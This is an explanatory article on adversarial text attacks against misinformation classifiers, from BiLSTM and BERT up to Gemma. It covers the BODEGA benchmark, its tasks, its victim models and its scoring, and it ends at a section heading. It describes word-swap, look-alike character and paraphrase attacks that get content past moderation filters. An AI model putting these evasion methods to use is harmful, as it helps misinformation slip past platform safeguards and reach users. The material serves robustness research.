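# Comparing adversarial text attacks across misinformation tasks and classifiers of different sizes

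## What an adversarial text attack is and why comparisons are difficult

An adversarial text attack makes small changes to a text until a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, puts it in a different category, even though a human reader would still take the same meaning from it. Researchers use these attacks to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier's decisions hold up when someone deliberately alters the input. Misinformation classifiers are a natural subject for this research because people who spread misinformation have a reason to reword a post that a platform has blocked. Comparing two attacks, or two classifiers under attack, is difficult because researchers must decide how much change to allow, and a sensible limit for a news article makes little sense for a single sentence.

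### Text classifiers and content moderation

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a category. To build one, developers collect many texts that people have already categorized (the training data). A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches those categories as often as possible. Misinformation classifiers usually have two categories, credible and non-credible.

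The classifier first computes a confidence score, typically a number between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be non-credible. It then chooses a category by comparing this score with a decision threshold, usually 0.5. Texts that score 0.95 and 0.51 are both classified as non-credible, but a very slight rewording may be enough to lower the second score below the threshold.

Large platforms use such classifiers either as a preliminary filter ahead of human moderators or as an automated detection system, according to *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023), which cites Google and Twitter for the second use. Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts it puts in the right category when tested on a fixed set it has not seen before. On a live platform, however, an author whose post the system rejects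 is likely to modify it and try again (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) surveys similar attacks on filters for spam, hate speech and satire.

### A one-word change

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion illustrate an adversarial attack with an invented headline: "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Similar messages circulated in Poland during a misinformation campaign in 2020. A platform that has dealt with such scares before will probably block the headline. Suppose its author replaces "approaching" with "coming", which would alarm readers just as much. If the classifier lets the new version through, that version is an adversarial example, a slightly modified text that changes the classifier's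 decision although its meaning and correct label should be unchanged.

In one experiment from the same paper, a small neural network had to recognise propaganda in single sentences. It gave a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" a propaganda score of about 0.95. An attack method tried 26 rewordings, and the one that worked replaced "Despite" with "Given", which lowered the score to about 0.45, just below the threshold. Przybyła and colleagues count this as a good-quality adversarial example because the change in meaning is small. A strict reader might object that "despite" and "given" express opposite logical relations, but the propaganda label still seems right because the loaded phrase about hysteria remains. Whether a rewording counts as a valid attack can depend on what one means by "the same meaning".

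In this research, the victim is the classifier under attack. An attack method is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples, and a query is one submission of a candidate text to the victim. According to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), the search aims to make the classifier get the modified text wrong while keeping the text as close as possible to the original. These aims conflict because heavier rewriting makes it easier to change the classifier's decision but harder to keep the meaning.

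### What the attacker knows and wants

Results also depend on how much the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which parts of the input push the score up or down. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's output for each input text, but definitions vary on what that output includes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes as black-box an attack that uses the victim model's confidence scores as well as its decisions. The scores help the attacker considerably because they show after each query whether a change moved the score in the right direction, even when the decision stayed the same.

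An attacker is unlikely to have white-box access to a platform's content filter, because platforms rarely publish their models and probably update them often. But the attacker may be able to guess something about the design, since developers tend to adopt the same few successful ones. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion therefore chose grey-box access, in which the attacker sees the victim's scores, a general description of its architecture and its training data, but not its weights. This is still more than an outsider would likely have when attacking a commercial platform, but it suits a robustness test, where underestimating the attacker is more dangerous than overestimating them.

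Comparisons also depend on the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, any change in the victim classifier's decision counts as success, whichever text is attacked. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular outcome. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) treat the two as equivalent when there are only two categories, because a decision that leaves one category must land in the other. The distinction still matters for misinformation because it affects which texts are attacked. An untargeted test records a success if rewording gets a reliable news report blocked, which a propagandist would not want, or if it makes the filter catch a false story it had wrongly passed. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion define a targeted attack that excludes both cases. It uses only non-credible texts that the victim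 had classified correctly, and it succeeds when the reworded texts pass as credible.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Researchers changed the pixels of a picture so slightly that people saw no difference, but the classifier gave a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues list the reasons this method does not carry over to text.

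Because pixel values are continuous, an attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate the direction in which to shift each pixel and shift it by a tiny amount. This is harder with text because words are discrete. A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, which could be shifted in the same way, but the result usually won't correspond to any actual word. Many text attacks therefore work by trial and error. They swap characters, replace words or paraphrase sentences, then query the victim classifier to see the effect on its output.

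The other difficulty is that readers can see the changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A misspelling is visible, and a spell-checker may correct it before the text reaches the classifier. Deleting a single "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. A tight limit on pixel changes is usually enough to guarantee that an image still shows the same object, but for text someone has to decide separately whether each change preserves the meaning.

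Morris and colleagues sort the possible requirements into four kinds: the changed text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original at the character level, and not look tampered with. They also note that a change can keep the meaning but make the original label wrong. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The same problem can arise in tasks that judge an article by its style.

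### Evaluation with a fixed limit

For years the standard answer was to fix a maximum permitted change in advance. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the rule as two conditions on a modified text X′ made from an original X:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the victim's decision, Sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest similarity the researchers accept. Other studies cap the share of words that may change. Either way, a text that satisfies the conditions counts as a full success, even if it only just satisfies them. Researchers then report the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, and a larger fall means a stronger attack or a weaker victim.

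Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, which ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the victim classifier's score, then replaces the highest-ranked words with near-synonyms. The table gives their results on five classification datasets against BERT, a pre-trained language model with about 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
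|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The fake news classifier had the highest accuracy after attack, but that figure alone cannot show why. Fake news may be harder to disguise, or the gap may come from the similarity rule or the length of the articles. The articles are some forty times longer than the single-sentence reviews, so changing 11.7% of an 885-word article means changing roughly a hundred words, compared with three or four in a review.

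The same limit on word changes affects short and long texts very differently. If a test allows changes to 10% of the words, an attack can change one word in a ten-word claim, which can be the date or name on which the truth of the claim depends. In a 700-word article it can change 70 words, enough to tone down most of the loaded adjectives and make it doubtful that the article is still partisan. A fixed cap of five words has the opposite problem, because it lets an attack rewrite half of the claim but barely change the article. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to 20% of the words in film reviews and 25% in a set of sentences that averaged nine words, or about two words per sentence. Their attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the sentences, and they attributed the gap to length. A simpler version succeeded on 52% of the reviews and none of the sentences. They add that a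 higher limit would have raised the success rate but lowered the quality of the examples.

That trade-off can distort a ranking of attack methods. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate texts and recombines the most promising ones. Morris and colleagues ran both search procedures under identical limits, against BERT on the single-sentence film reviews. The genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's own limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under much stricter ones, so TextFooler's apparent lead had come from looser limits. Tightening the limits had a much larger effect than changing the search procedure, lowering success rates from about 90% to about 10% against the same model. Across five datasets, the stricter limits cut TextFooler's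 success rate by between 71 and 88 percentage points.

Staying within a limit also doesn't guarantee that the original label still holds. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which uses one language model to propose replacement words for attacking another, reports average accuracy below 10% after the attack, with fewer than 10% of the words changed. But in a study of nine word-based attacks, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals. If the rewording has changed the correct answer, the classifier's new decision may be right, but it still lowers the measured accuracy.

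Accuracy after attack also does not account for the number of queries. A social media platform accepts an estimated 10 to 100 posts a day from one user, according to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024). At 100 a day, the 4,403 queries that TextFooler needed for an average fake news article would take more than six weeks.

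### From separate studies to a common benchmark

Studies of misinformation classifiers were also hard to compare because they rarely tested the same thing. Some researchers edited texts by hand, while others added a misleading comment below a post or attacked a detector of automated accounts. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion reviewed this work and found that virtually every experiment used its own dataset, classifier and attack technique. If accuracy fell by 40 points in one study and 70 in another, the difference could come from any of these, or from how much the attack was allowed to change the text. The three researchers knew of only one earlier reusable benchmark for text attacks, and it covered topics and sentiment.

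The BODEGA benchmark, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, was created in response to these difficulties. It provides four misinformation tasks with about 400 texts each to attack, victim classifiers of different sizes, and a common scoring procedure. BODEGA sets no limit on how much an attack may change a text. An attack earns credit only if it changes the victim's decision, and it earns more when it preserves more of the original meaning and spelling.

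InCrediblAE, a shared task at the CLEF 2024 conference, turned the benchmark into an open competition. Six teams attacked three victims on the four BODEGA tasks and a new one on COVID-19 misinformation. The organisers revealed one of the victims only a week before the deadline. Human annotators then checked a sample of the successful examples for changes in meaning.

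## Preparing the tasks and the victim classifiers

To compare attacks, researchers need texts to attack and classifiers trained to label them. BODEGA adapts other researchers' published datasets for its four tasks. "Non-credible" means something different in each of these tasks and in the COVID-19 task from the InCrediblAE shared task. It can describe an article from a partisan publisher, a sentence with a manipulative phrase, a claim that the evidence refutes, a discussion that began with a rumour, or a tweet that supports a known falsehood.

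Each dataset has a training set and an attack set, whose texts the attack methods try to modify. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the set sizes and overall shares below, and later work by Przybyła and colleagues on attacks with few queries gives the mean lengths. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) counts the non-credible texts in each attack set.

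| Task | Unit of text | Mean length in words | Training set | Attack set | Non-credible in attack set | Non-credible overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | Article | 709 | 60,235 | 400 | 202 | 50.0% |
| Propaganda | Sentence | 24 | 12,675 | 416 | 123 | 29.4% |
| Fact checking | Claim with evidence | 41 | 172,763 | 405 | 205 | 51.3% |
| Rumours | Twitter thread | 320 | 8,694 | 415 | 136 | 32.7% |
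| COVID-19 | Tweet and a known false claim | – | 1,130 | 595 | 280 | 42.6% |

BODEGA uses small attack sets because some attack methods need a lot of computation. The sets are big enough to reveal large differences but not small ones, especially in targeted attacks, which leave out all the credible texts. A targeted test on propaganda therefore starts with at most 123 sentences. With 123, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points.

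### Hyperpartisan news

Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) organised a competition to detect hyperpartisan news, which they define as news that takes an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint (*SemEval-2019 Task 4*). BODEGA reuses a tenth of the competition's training articles. Journalists at BuzzFeed and the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated each publisher's overall bias, and every article takes its label from its publisher. BODEGA counts articles from hyperpartisan publishers on either side as non-credible and all others as credible. The victim receives the article's text and cannot look up facts, so it has to rely mainly on style.

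The main advantage of labelling publishers is cost. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a paper on a Dutch news dataset, notes that paying people to read and judge every article is expensive, whereas one judgement about a publisher labels everything it has published. The method assumes that partisan publishers print more partisan articles than others do. It mislabels any neutral article from a partisan publisher and any partisan article from a neutral one.

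These errors affect attack results as well as training. A football report from a hyperpartisan site is labelled non-credible even if it contains nothing partisan. If an attack changes the victim's decision on that report, BODEGA records a success, although the new decision is arguably better. The label also stays the same however much an attack changes the text, because the article still comes from a hyperpartisan publisher.

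Competitors in the original task knew that the labels were noisy. Lee, Liu and Fung (2019), in *Team yeon-zi at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, built their system around removing this noise. It reached 75.8% accuracy on the competition's separate test set, which had labels for individual articles. Classifiers could also learn to recognise particular publishers. In a trial release of the data, *SemEval 2019 Task 4*, the organisers prevented this by keeping every publisher in the training set out of the validation set. If the final data follow the same rule, BODEGA's victims must classify articles from publishers that were not in their training data.

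### Propaganda in single sentences

The propaganda data come from a later competition, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020). Its organisers collected articles published between mid-2017 and early 2019 from 13 propaganda outlets and 36 others, again using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Here, though, the outlet only determined which articles they collected. Professional annotators then marked each passage that used one of 14 propaganda techniques, such as name-calling or flag-waving. Loaded language was by far the most common technique.

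The organisers released 371 of the 536 articles with their annotations. BODEGA split these into sentences and labelled a sentence non-credible if any part of it fell within a marked passage. It then set aside a random 20% of the articles for testing, so sentences from the same article cannot appear in both training and testing.

This labelling is much more precise than a label for a whole publisher, but it requires difficult judgements. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) describes an earlier project with a similar corpus and reports that crowdsourcing was unsuitable because annotators needed considerable time to learn all the techniques. Annotating 451 articles took 395 hours, or more than 50 minutes per article. In a preliminary exercise, four annotators independently marked six articles. Their agreement on which passages contained propaganda was only 0.34, on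 a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Agreement in the corpus that BODEGA uses averages about 0.6. When an attack changes a classifier's decision on a sentence, trained people may therefore also disagree about that sentence.

Propaganda can be true or make no factual claim. One non-credible example in BODEGA is a rhetorical question about what outcome could justify another American war. The annotators marked it as flag-waving. The task tests whether a classifier recognises a manipulative style, and a single phrase may decide the label of a whole sentence.

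### Fact checking against evidence

In the fact-checking task, the victim receives a claim and passages from Wikipedia and decides whether the passages support or refute the claim. The pairs come from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators used sentences from Wikipedia to write claims that each contained one piece of information (*FEVER*, 2018). They then wrote altered versions, called mutations, some of which were false. The designers highlighted mutations containing "not" to discourage annotators from simply negating the original.

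In a separate round, annotators found the relevant evidence and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, according to *CFEVER* (2024), a paper on a Chinese counterpart to FEVER. To obtain a yes/no decision, BODEGA drops the third category and treats supported claims as credible and refuted claims as non-credible. It joins all the evidence for a claim into one text and includes the article titles, since an encyclopaedia passage may make little sense without them.

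BODEGA's training, development and attack sets contain 192,178 pairs in total, more than the number of claims in FEVER even before the third category is removed. Some claims must therefore appear more than once, presumably with different evidence.

Of the five tasks, this one has the clearest definition of a correct answer, but it least resembles misinformation as people encounter it. For example, an annotator invented BODEGA's refuted claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica, and nobody was trying to spread it. Checking real misinformation may also require several sources, while a single Wikipedia page is enough to verify 87% of FEVER's claims, according to a finding cited in *CFEVER*.

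BODEGA lets the attacker edit the evidence as well as the claim. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that real fact-checking systems often use Wikipedia, where vandals alter articles and hoaxers invent new ones. But changing the evidence can change the correct answer. The evidence about Bowie describes him as one of the world's best-selling artists. If an attack replaced "the world's" with "Jamaica's", the passage would no longer clearly refute the claim, and a victim that changed its decision might be classifying the new pair correctly.

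### Rumour threads

In this task, a rumour is information that spreads without a reliable source. The victim receives a Twitter thread, made up of an initial post and other users' replies joined into one text. A thread is non-credible if its first post contains a rumour. Some rumours turn out to be true, so "non-credible" does not mean false here either. One of BODEGA's non-credible threads starts with reports, which proved correct, that the suspects in the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo had been killed.

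The rumour labels in BODEGA are only partly the work of expert annotators, although Przybyła and colleagues describe the labels in all four tasks that way. The rumour threads come from *Neural Language Model Based Training Data Augmentation for Weakly Supervised Early Rumor Detection* (2019), in which Han, Gao and Ciravegna set out to enlarge a small collection without labelling every new tweet by hand. They worked with six events: the Boston marathon bombings, the Ferguson unrest, the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash.

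For five of the events, they wrote short reference sentences summarising the rumours in PHEME, a collection of manually labelled rumours and non-rumours. PHEME did not cover Boston, so they built its references from two other sources. They selected 335 tweets from a collection about disasters and sorted them by hand. They also included every Boston rumour that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated, whether true or false.

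A language model then converted the reference sentences and a much larger pool of unlabelled tweets into lists of numbers. The researchers measured the similarity between these lists, using one threshold to select new rumours and another to select new non-rumours. For Charlie Hebdo, they compared 60 references with about 4.3 million candidate tweets. They then collected the replies to each selected tweet. The method increased the number of labelled initial tweets by nearly 200% and the number of threads by 100%. On those figures, automatic labels would account for at least half of the enlarged dataset.

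This method's weakness is that tweets can be similar without making the same claim. "The airspace is closed" and "The airspace is not closed" share almost all their words. Han and colleagues' example of a rumour category, about the closure of Sydney's airspace, includes both a post that spreads the story and one that corrects it. When an attack changes the victim's decision on a thread like that, it isn't obvious which decision was wrong.

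BODEGA uses the Charlie Hebdo threads for the attack and development sets and trains the victims on the other five events. This is realistic because a platform's classifier has to handle events that happened after its training. But all 415 attacked threads concern a single event, and the same names, places and hashtags recur. A different event might have made the test noticeably easier or harder.

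BODEGA also lets the attacker modify replies, which raises a similar question to modifying evidence in fact checking. Przybyła and colleagues argue that an attacker could post replies from anonymous accounts. That would add text to a thread, but it is harder to see how an attacker could reword a reply someone else has already posted.

### COVID-19 tweets

For the fifth task, the shared task's organisers used tweets annotated by experts. The victim has to classify a tweet as non-credible if it supports a known false claim about the disease. The original annotation separated tweets that debunk the claim from irrelevant ones, but the organisers merged these into one credible category.

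After the merger, a victim can classify a tweet as "credible" either because it looks like a refutation or because it looks as if it were about something else. An attack on a tweet that promotes a false cure can therefore succeed by making the tweet look off-topic, even if it doesn't look like a refutation.

The training set is also small, with 1,130 tweets compared with 172,763 pairs for fact checking. The attack set makes up more than a third of all the data, and about 47% of its texts are non-credible, compared with 40% in the training set. The shared task did not use Gemma as a victim, so only the other four tasks allow comparisons between small classifiers and billion-parameter language models.

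### How the victims work

BODEGA trains a separate copy of each of its four victim classifiers for every task. The smallest is a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). A tokeniser divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then replaces each token with a list of 32 numbers and processes the tokens one at a time, updating an internal memory. One half of the network reads from beginning to end and the other from end to beginning. Each half produces a summary of 128 numbers, and a final layer turns the combined 256 numbers into probabilities for the two categories.

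The BiLSTM has about 1 million parameters, most of them in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Its weights start at random values, so everything it learns about language comes from the training texts for its task. Przybyła and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs (complete passes through the training set).

BERT is a transformer, a type of network that calculates each token's representation from the other tokens in the text instead of carrying a memory from one token to the next. It was pretrained on a large body of general text, learning to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. Przybyła and colleagues then added a classification layer and continued training for five epochs, a process called fine-tuning. They let all the weights change, but set the initial learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, to 0.00005, compared with 0.001 for the BiLSTM.

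The BiLSTM and BERT process only the beginning of a long text. Przybyła and colleagues give the maximum input length as 512 for the BiLSTM and "512 characters" for BERT. They probably meant tokens, since BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and 512 characters would be fewer than 100 words. Even 512 tokens is only around 400 words of ordinary English, while the average news article in BODEGA has 709. A change near the end of such an article cannot affect the victim's decision, but it still makes the text less similar to the original.

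The two largest victims are versions of Gemma, Google's family of language models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Gemma learned in pretraining to predict the next token in a text, which is how it normally generates answers. In BODEGA, a classification layer produces a score instead, as with BERT, and attack methods interact with Gemma in the same way as with the smaller victims.

### Fine-tuning Gemma with QLoRA

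Changing all 7 billion weights would require a lot of memory, because the training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Przybyła and colleagues therefore used QLoRA, which combines two ways of saving memory.

The first is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, which it builds from two much smaller matrices, B and A. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the adapted matrix is

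W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number the researcher chooses. Training then adjusts r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns and a rank of 8, that is 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million, or about 0.5%. However, the product of two such narrow matrices can only represent fairly simple corrections.

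The Q stands for quantisation, which means storing numbers less precisely. Language models commonly use 16 bits for each weight. QLoRA typically stores the unchanged weights in 4 bits, so each one can take only 16 values within its block of weights. This reduces the storage for 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The small matrices keep a higher precision, and training can adjust them to partly compensate for the rounding.

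A Gemma victim is therefore a rounded copy of the original model with a limited correction added. BERT's training had no such restriction. If an attack succeeds more often against one than the other, the difference in training may be part of the reason.

### How well the victims classify unmodified texts

Przybyła and colleagues measure the victims' performance with the F-score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of texts classified as non-credible that really are non-credible. Recall is the share of all non-credible texts that the classifier finds. The formula is

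F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 100 propaganda sentences. A classifier flags 80 sentences, and 60 of them are propaganda. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F-score is 0.67. When precision and recall differ, the F-score is closer to the lower one, so a classifier can't get a high F-score by doing well on only one of them.

The F-score is more informative than accuracy when one category is rare. A classifier that called every sentence credible would have about 71% accuracy on the propaganda task but an F-score of zero, because it would never find any propaganda. A classifier that called everything non-credible is a useful baseline. It would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of non-credible texts. The last column of the table shows its F-score, calculated from the overall shares given earlier.

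| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Calling everything non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.708 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.760 | 0.667 |
| Propaganda | 0.486 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.684 | 0.455 |
| Fact checking | 0.753 | 0.936 | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.678 |
| Rumours | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.723 | 0.493 |

The BiLSTM is only slightly better than the baseline on propaganda and news. Because it has learned so little on these tasks, fooling it is a modest achievement, and its decisions may be easy to change simply because many of its scores are close to the threshold. Fact checking is the only task on which any victim performs almost perfectly.

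Because of these differences, targeted attacks on two victims can also include different texts from the same attack set. A targeted attack on a victim with higher recall includes more texts, and the additional ones may be borderline cases that a weaker victim missed.

In the results reported by Przybyła and colleagues, Gemma beats BERT in six of eight comparisons, usually by a few hundredths. Gemma 2B scores lower than BERT on propaganda, and Gemma 7B scores lower than BERT on rumours. These two results contradict the paper's statement that the Gemma models outperform BERT on all tasks. Gemma 7B also scores lower than Gemma 2B on news and rumours.

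These small gaps are harder to trust if the F-scores come from few texts, and the paper is inconsistent about which texts were used. According to the main text, the scores cover the development and attack sets together, but the table's caption mentions only the attack set. For propaganda, the combined sets contain 3,736 sentences, while the attack set contains 416, of which only 123 are propaganda. With so few, chance could easily produce the gap of 0.014 between BERT and Gemma 2B. That gap would remain uncertain even with the combined sets, though they would make the larger gap between BERT and Gemma 7B on rumours more convincing.

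BERT's lead over the BiLSTM is largest in fact checking, at 0.183 compared with 0.155 for propaganda, even though fact checking has the most training examples. This is another mismatch with the explanation given by Przybyła and colleagues, who argue that pretraining helps most when training data are scarce, and that the lead is therefore largest for propaganda and smallest for news. Propaganda and news do have the smallest and largest training sets when measured in words. But the nature of the task may matter as much as the amount of data. To check a claim, a classifier has to relate it to the evidence, which is probably difficult for a small network that compresses both into 256 numbers.

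### What differs besides size

The paper lists BERT at 340 million parameters, but that is the size of BERT-large. The model it names, bert-base-uncased, has about 110 million. With the corrected figure, Gemma 2B is about 18 times as large as BERT instead of six times, though the order of the victims by size stays the same. The victims also differ in ways other than size.

| | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B and 7B |
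|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent network that runs in both directions | Transformer that uses context on both sides of a token | Transformer that uses only the context before a token |
| Pretraining | None | Predicting hidden words | Predicting the next token |
| Tokeniser | BERT's, which ignores capitals | BERT's, which ignores capitals | Gemma's own, which keeps capitals |
| Training for the task | All weights, from random values | All weights, from pretrained values | Small added matrices, with the original weights fixed |
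| Numerical precision | Standard | Standard | Reduced for the fixed weights |

The tokeniser can influence an attack. When an attack misspells a word, the tokeniser usually breaks the unfamiliar spelling into fragments. BERT's and Gemma's tokenisers may break it in different places, so the same typo can disrupt one victim more than the other. The tokeniser also determines whether a victim can use capital letters as a possible sign of partisan style. Gemma can, but the BiLSTM and BERT receive the same tokens for a headline in capitals as for one in lower case.

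The BiLSTM and BERT share a tokeniser but differ in architecture and pretraining, and BERT differs from Gemma in every row of the table. The shared task's third victim, an adversarially trained version of the BERT-like model RoBERTa, also differs in training data. In BODEGA, the comparison between the two Gemma models comes closest to testing size alone, because they have the same general design, tokeniser and fine-tuning method. Attacking BERT models trained with and without QLoRA could show how much the fine-tuning method matters, but BODEGA's experiments don't include a BERT trained with QLoRA.

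## Scoring an attack by success, meaning and characters

After an attack, researchers need to turn the pairs of original and modified texts into a score. BODEGA multiplies three component scores rather than setting a fixed limit on changes because, as Przybyła and colleagues argue, nobody knows how many words one can swap in a real news article before its credibility label stops being valid.

For an original text X and a modified text X′, the formula is

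BODEGA score(X, X′) = confusion score × semantic score × character score

The confusion score is 1 if the victim's decision on X′ differs from its decision on X, and 0 otherwise. The semantic score measures similarity of meaning and the character score measures similarity of spelling, both from 0 to 1. A failed attack gets a BODEGA score of 0, however similar the two texts are. An experiment's score is the average over all attacked texts, including the failures.

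### Measuring meaning with BLEURT

The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that Google developed to evaluate computer-generated text such as machine translations. Many older metrics count the words a sentence shares with a reference sentence. According to Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, these metrics reward sentences that look like the reference even if they don't capture its meaning, and penalise paraphrases.

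According to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, BLEURT's developers continued pretraining a BERT model on synthetic data, then trained it on human judgements from WMT, a machine translation conference. The synthetic data include pairs of sentences that contradict each other. These pairs matter for adversarial examples because a good metric should penalise an added "not" much more than a synonym.

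BODEGA uses BLEURT-20, whose scores usually lie between 0 and 1. BODEGA moves scores that fall slightly outside this range to the nearest limit. The BLEURT developers' documentation, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, describes the scores as noisy and recommends averaging them over many sentences. The semantic score of a single propaganda sentence is therefore only a rough estimate, while an average over several hundred is more reliable. Averaging doesn't correct systematic errors, though. If BLEURT scores tweets inaccurately because they look so different from the translations it was trained on, the average for rumour threads will be wrong too.

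BLEURT compares individual sentences, so BODEGA has to divide longer texts before scoring them. For a news article or a rumour thread, it

1. splits the original and the modified text into sentences with a program called LAMBO,
2. pairs the sentences whose spelling is most similar, and
3. calculates the BLEURT score of each pair and averages the results.

Propaganda texts are already single sentences. In fact checking, BODEGA only separates the claim from the evidence.

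The average gives every pair the same weight, so a three-word reply in a rumour thread counts as much as the post that started the rumour. In fact checking, the claim accounts for half of the semantic score even if the evidence is several times longer.

### Counting character edits

The character score uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The formula is

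Character score = 1 − Levenshtein distance / length of the longer text

Identical texts score 1. Two texts of equal length score 0 if every character needs replacing.

Przybyła and colleagues include this score because some attacks rely on visual resemblance, such as replacing both "l"s in "call" with vertical bars. Readers may not notice this change, and its Levenshtein distance is only 2. Replacing them with two "q"s, which any reader would notice, also gives a distance of 2, because Levenshtein distance counts edits regardless of what the characters look like.

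Multiplying the scores also limits how much a high character score can help this kind of attack. If BLEURT doesn't recognise the altered word and gives the sentence a low semantic score, the product stays low even when the character score is 0.99.

### One sentence scored step by step

In Przybyła and colleagues' example from the propaganda task, BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a 23-word sentence about the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. The BiLSTM had classified the sentence as propaganda with 94.76% confidence, but after the change it classified it as not propaganda with 54.65% confidence. The confusion score is 1 because the classification changed, and it would also be 1 if the confidence in the new classification were 99%.

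To get from "Despite" to "Given" with as few edits as possible, one can delete "D", "e" and "s", replace "p" with "G", keep "i", replace "t" with "v", keep "e" and add "n". That makes six edits. The original sentence has 131 characters and the new one has 129, so

Character score = 1 − 6/131 ≈ 0.95

BODEGA's scoring ignores differences in spacing, but even with no spaces the sentence would have 109 characters, and its character score would still be about 0.94.

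Suppose, purely for illustration, that BLEURT gives the pair a semantic score of 0.80. Then

BODEGA score = 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

With a semantic score of 0.60, the result would be 0.57. The doubt about whether "given" preserves the meaning of "despite" therefore has a large effect on the result, and only the semantic score can reflect it. If the victim classifier had still given propaganda a 51% probability, the BODEGA score would be 0.

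### Different attacks with similar scores

Przybyła and colleagues report the following results for untargeted attacks on hyperpartisan news, averaged over BODEGA's four victim classifiers. BERT-ATTACK replaces words, DeepWordBug alters characters, and SCPN paraphrases whole sentences.

| Attack method | Confusion | Semantic | Character | BODEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
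| DeepWordBug | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SCPN | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

By success rate alone, SCPN would rank close to BERT-ATTACK, but its output has almost nothing in common with the original articles. Its character score is only 0.02. Even unrelated English passages of equal length usually have more letters in common than that, so SCPN probably returned only a sentence or so for each article. BODEGA is right to give SCPN no credit for changing the victims' decisions this way, since hardly any of the original text remained.

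DeepWordBug, by contrast, leaves more than 99% of the characters intact but changes the classifier's decision on only a third of the articles.

The BODEGA score is a product, so it can't distinguish an attack that rarely succeeds but changes the text little from one that often succeeds but changes it a lot. In the InCrediblAE shared task, the SINAI team, which replaced letters with look-alike characters, scored 0.26 for propaganda against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, and the Palöri team, which replaced words, scored 0.25. SINAI succeeded on 31% of the sentences, with a semantic score of 0.89, while Palöri succeeded on 54%, with a semantic score of 0.55. If a text needs a semantic score of at least 0.8 to be usable as misinformation, SINAI's attack is probably the more dangerous one.

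### What the averages include

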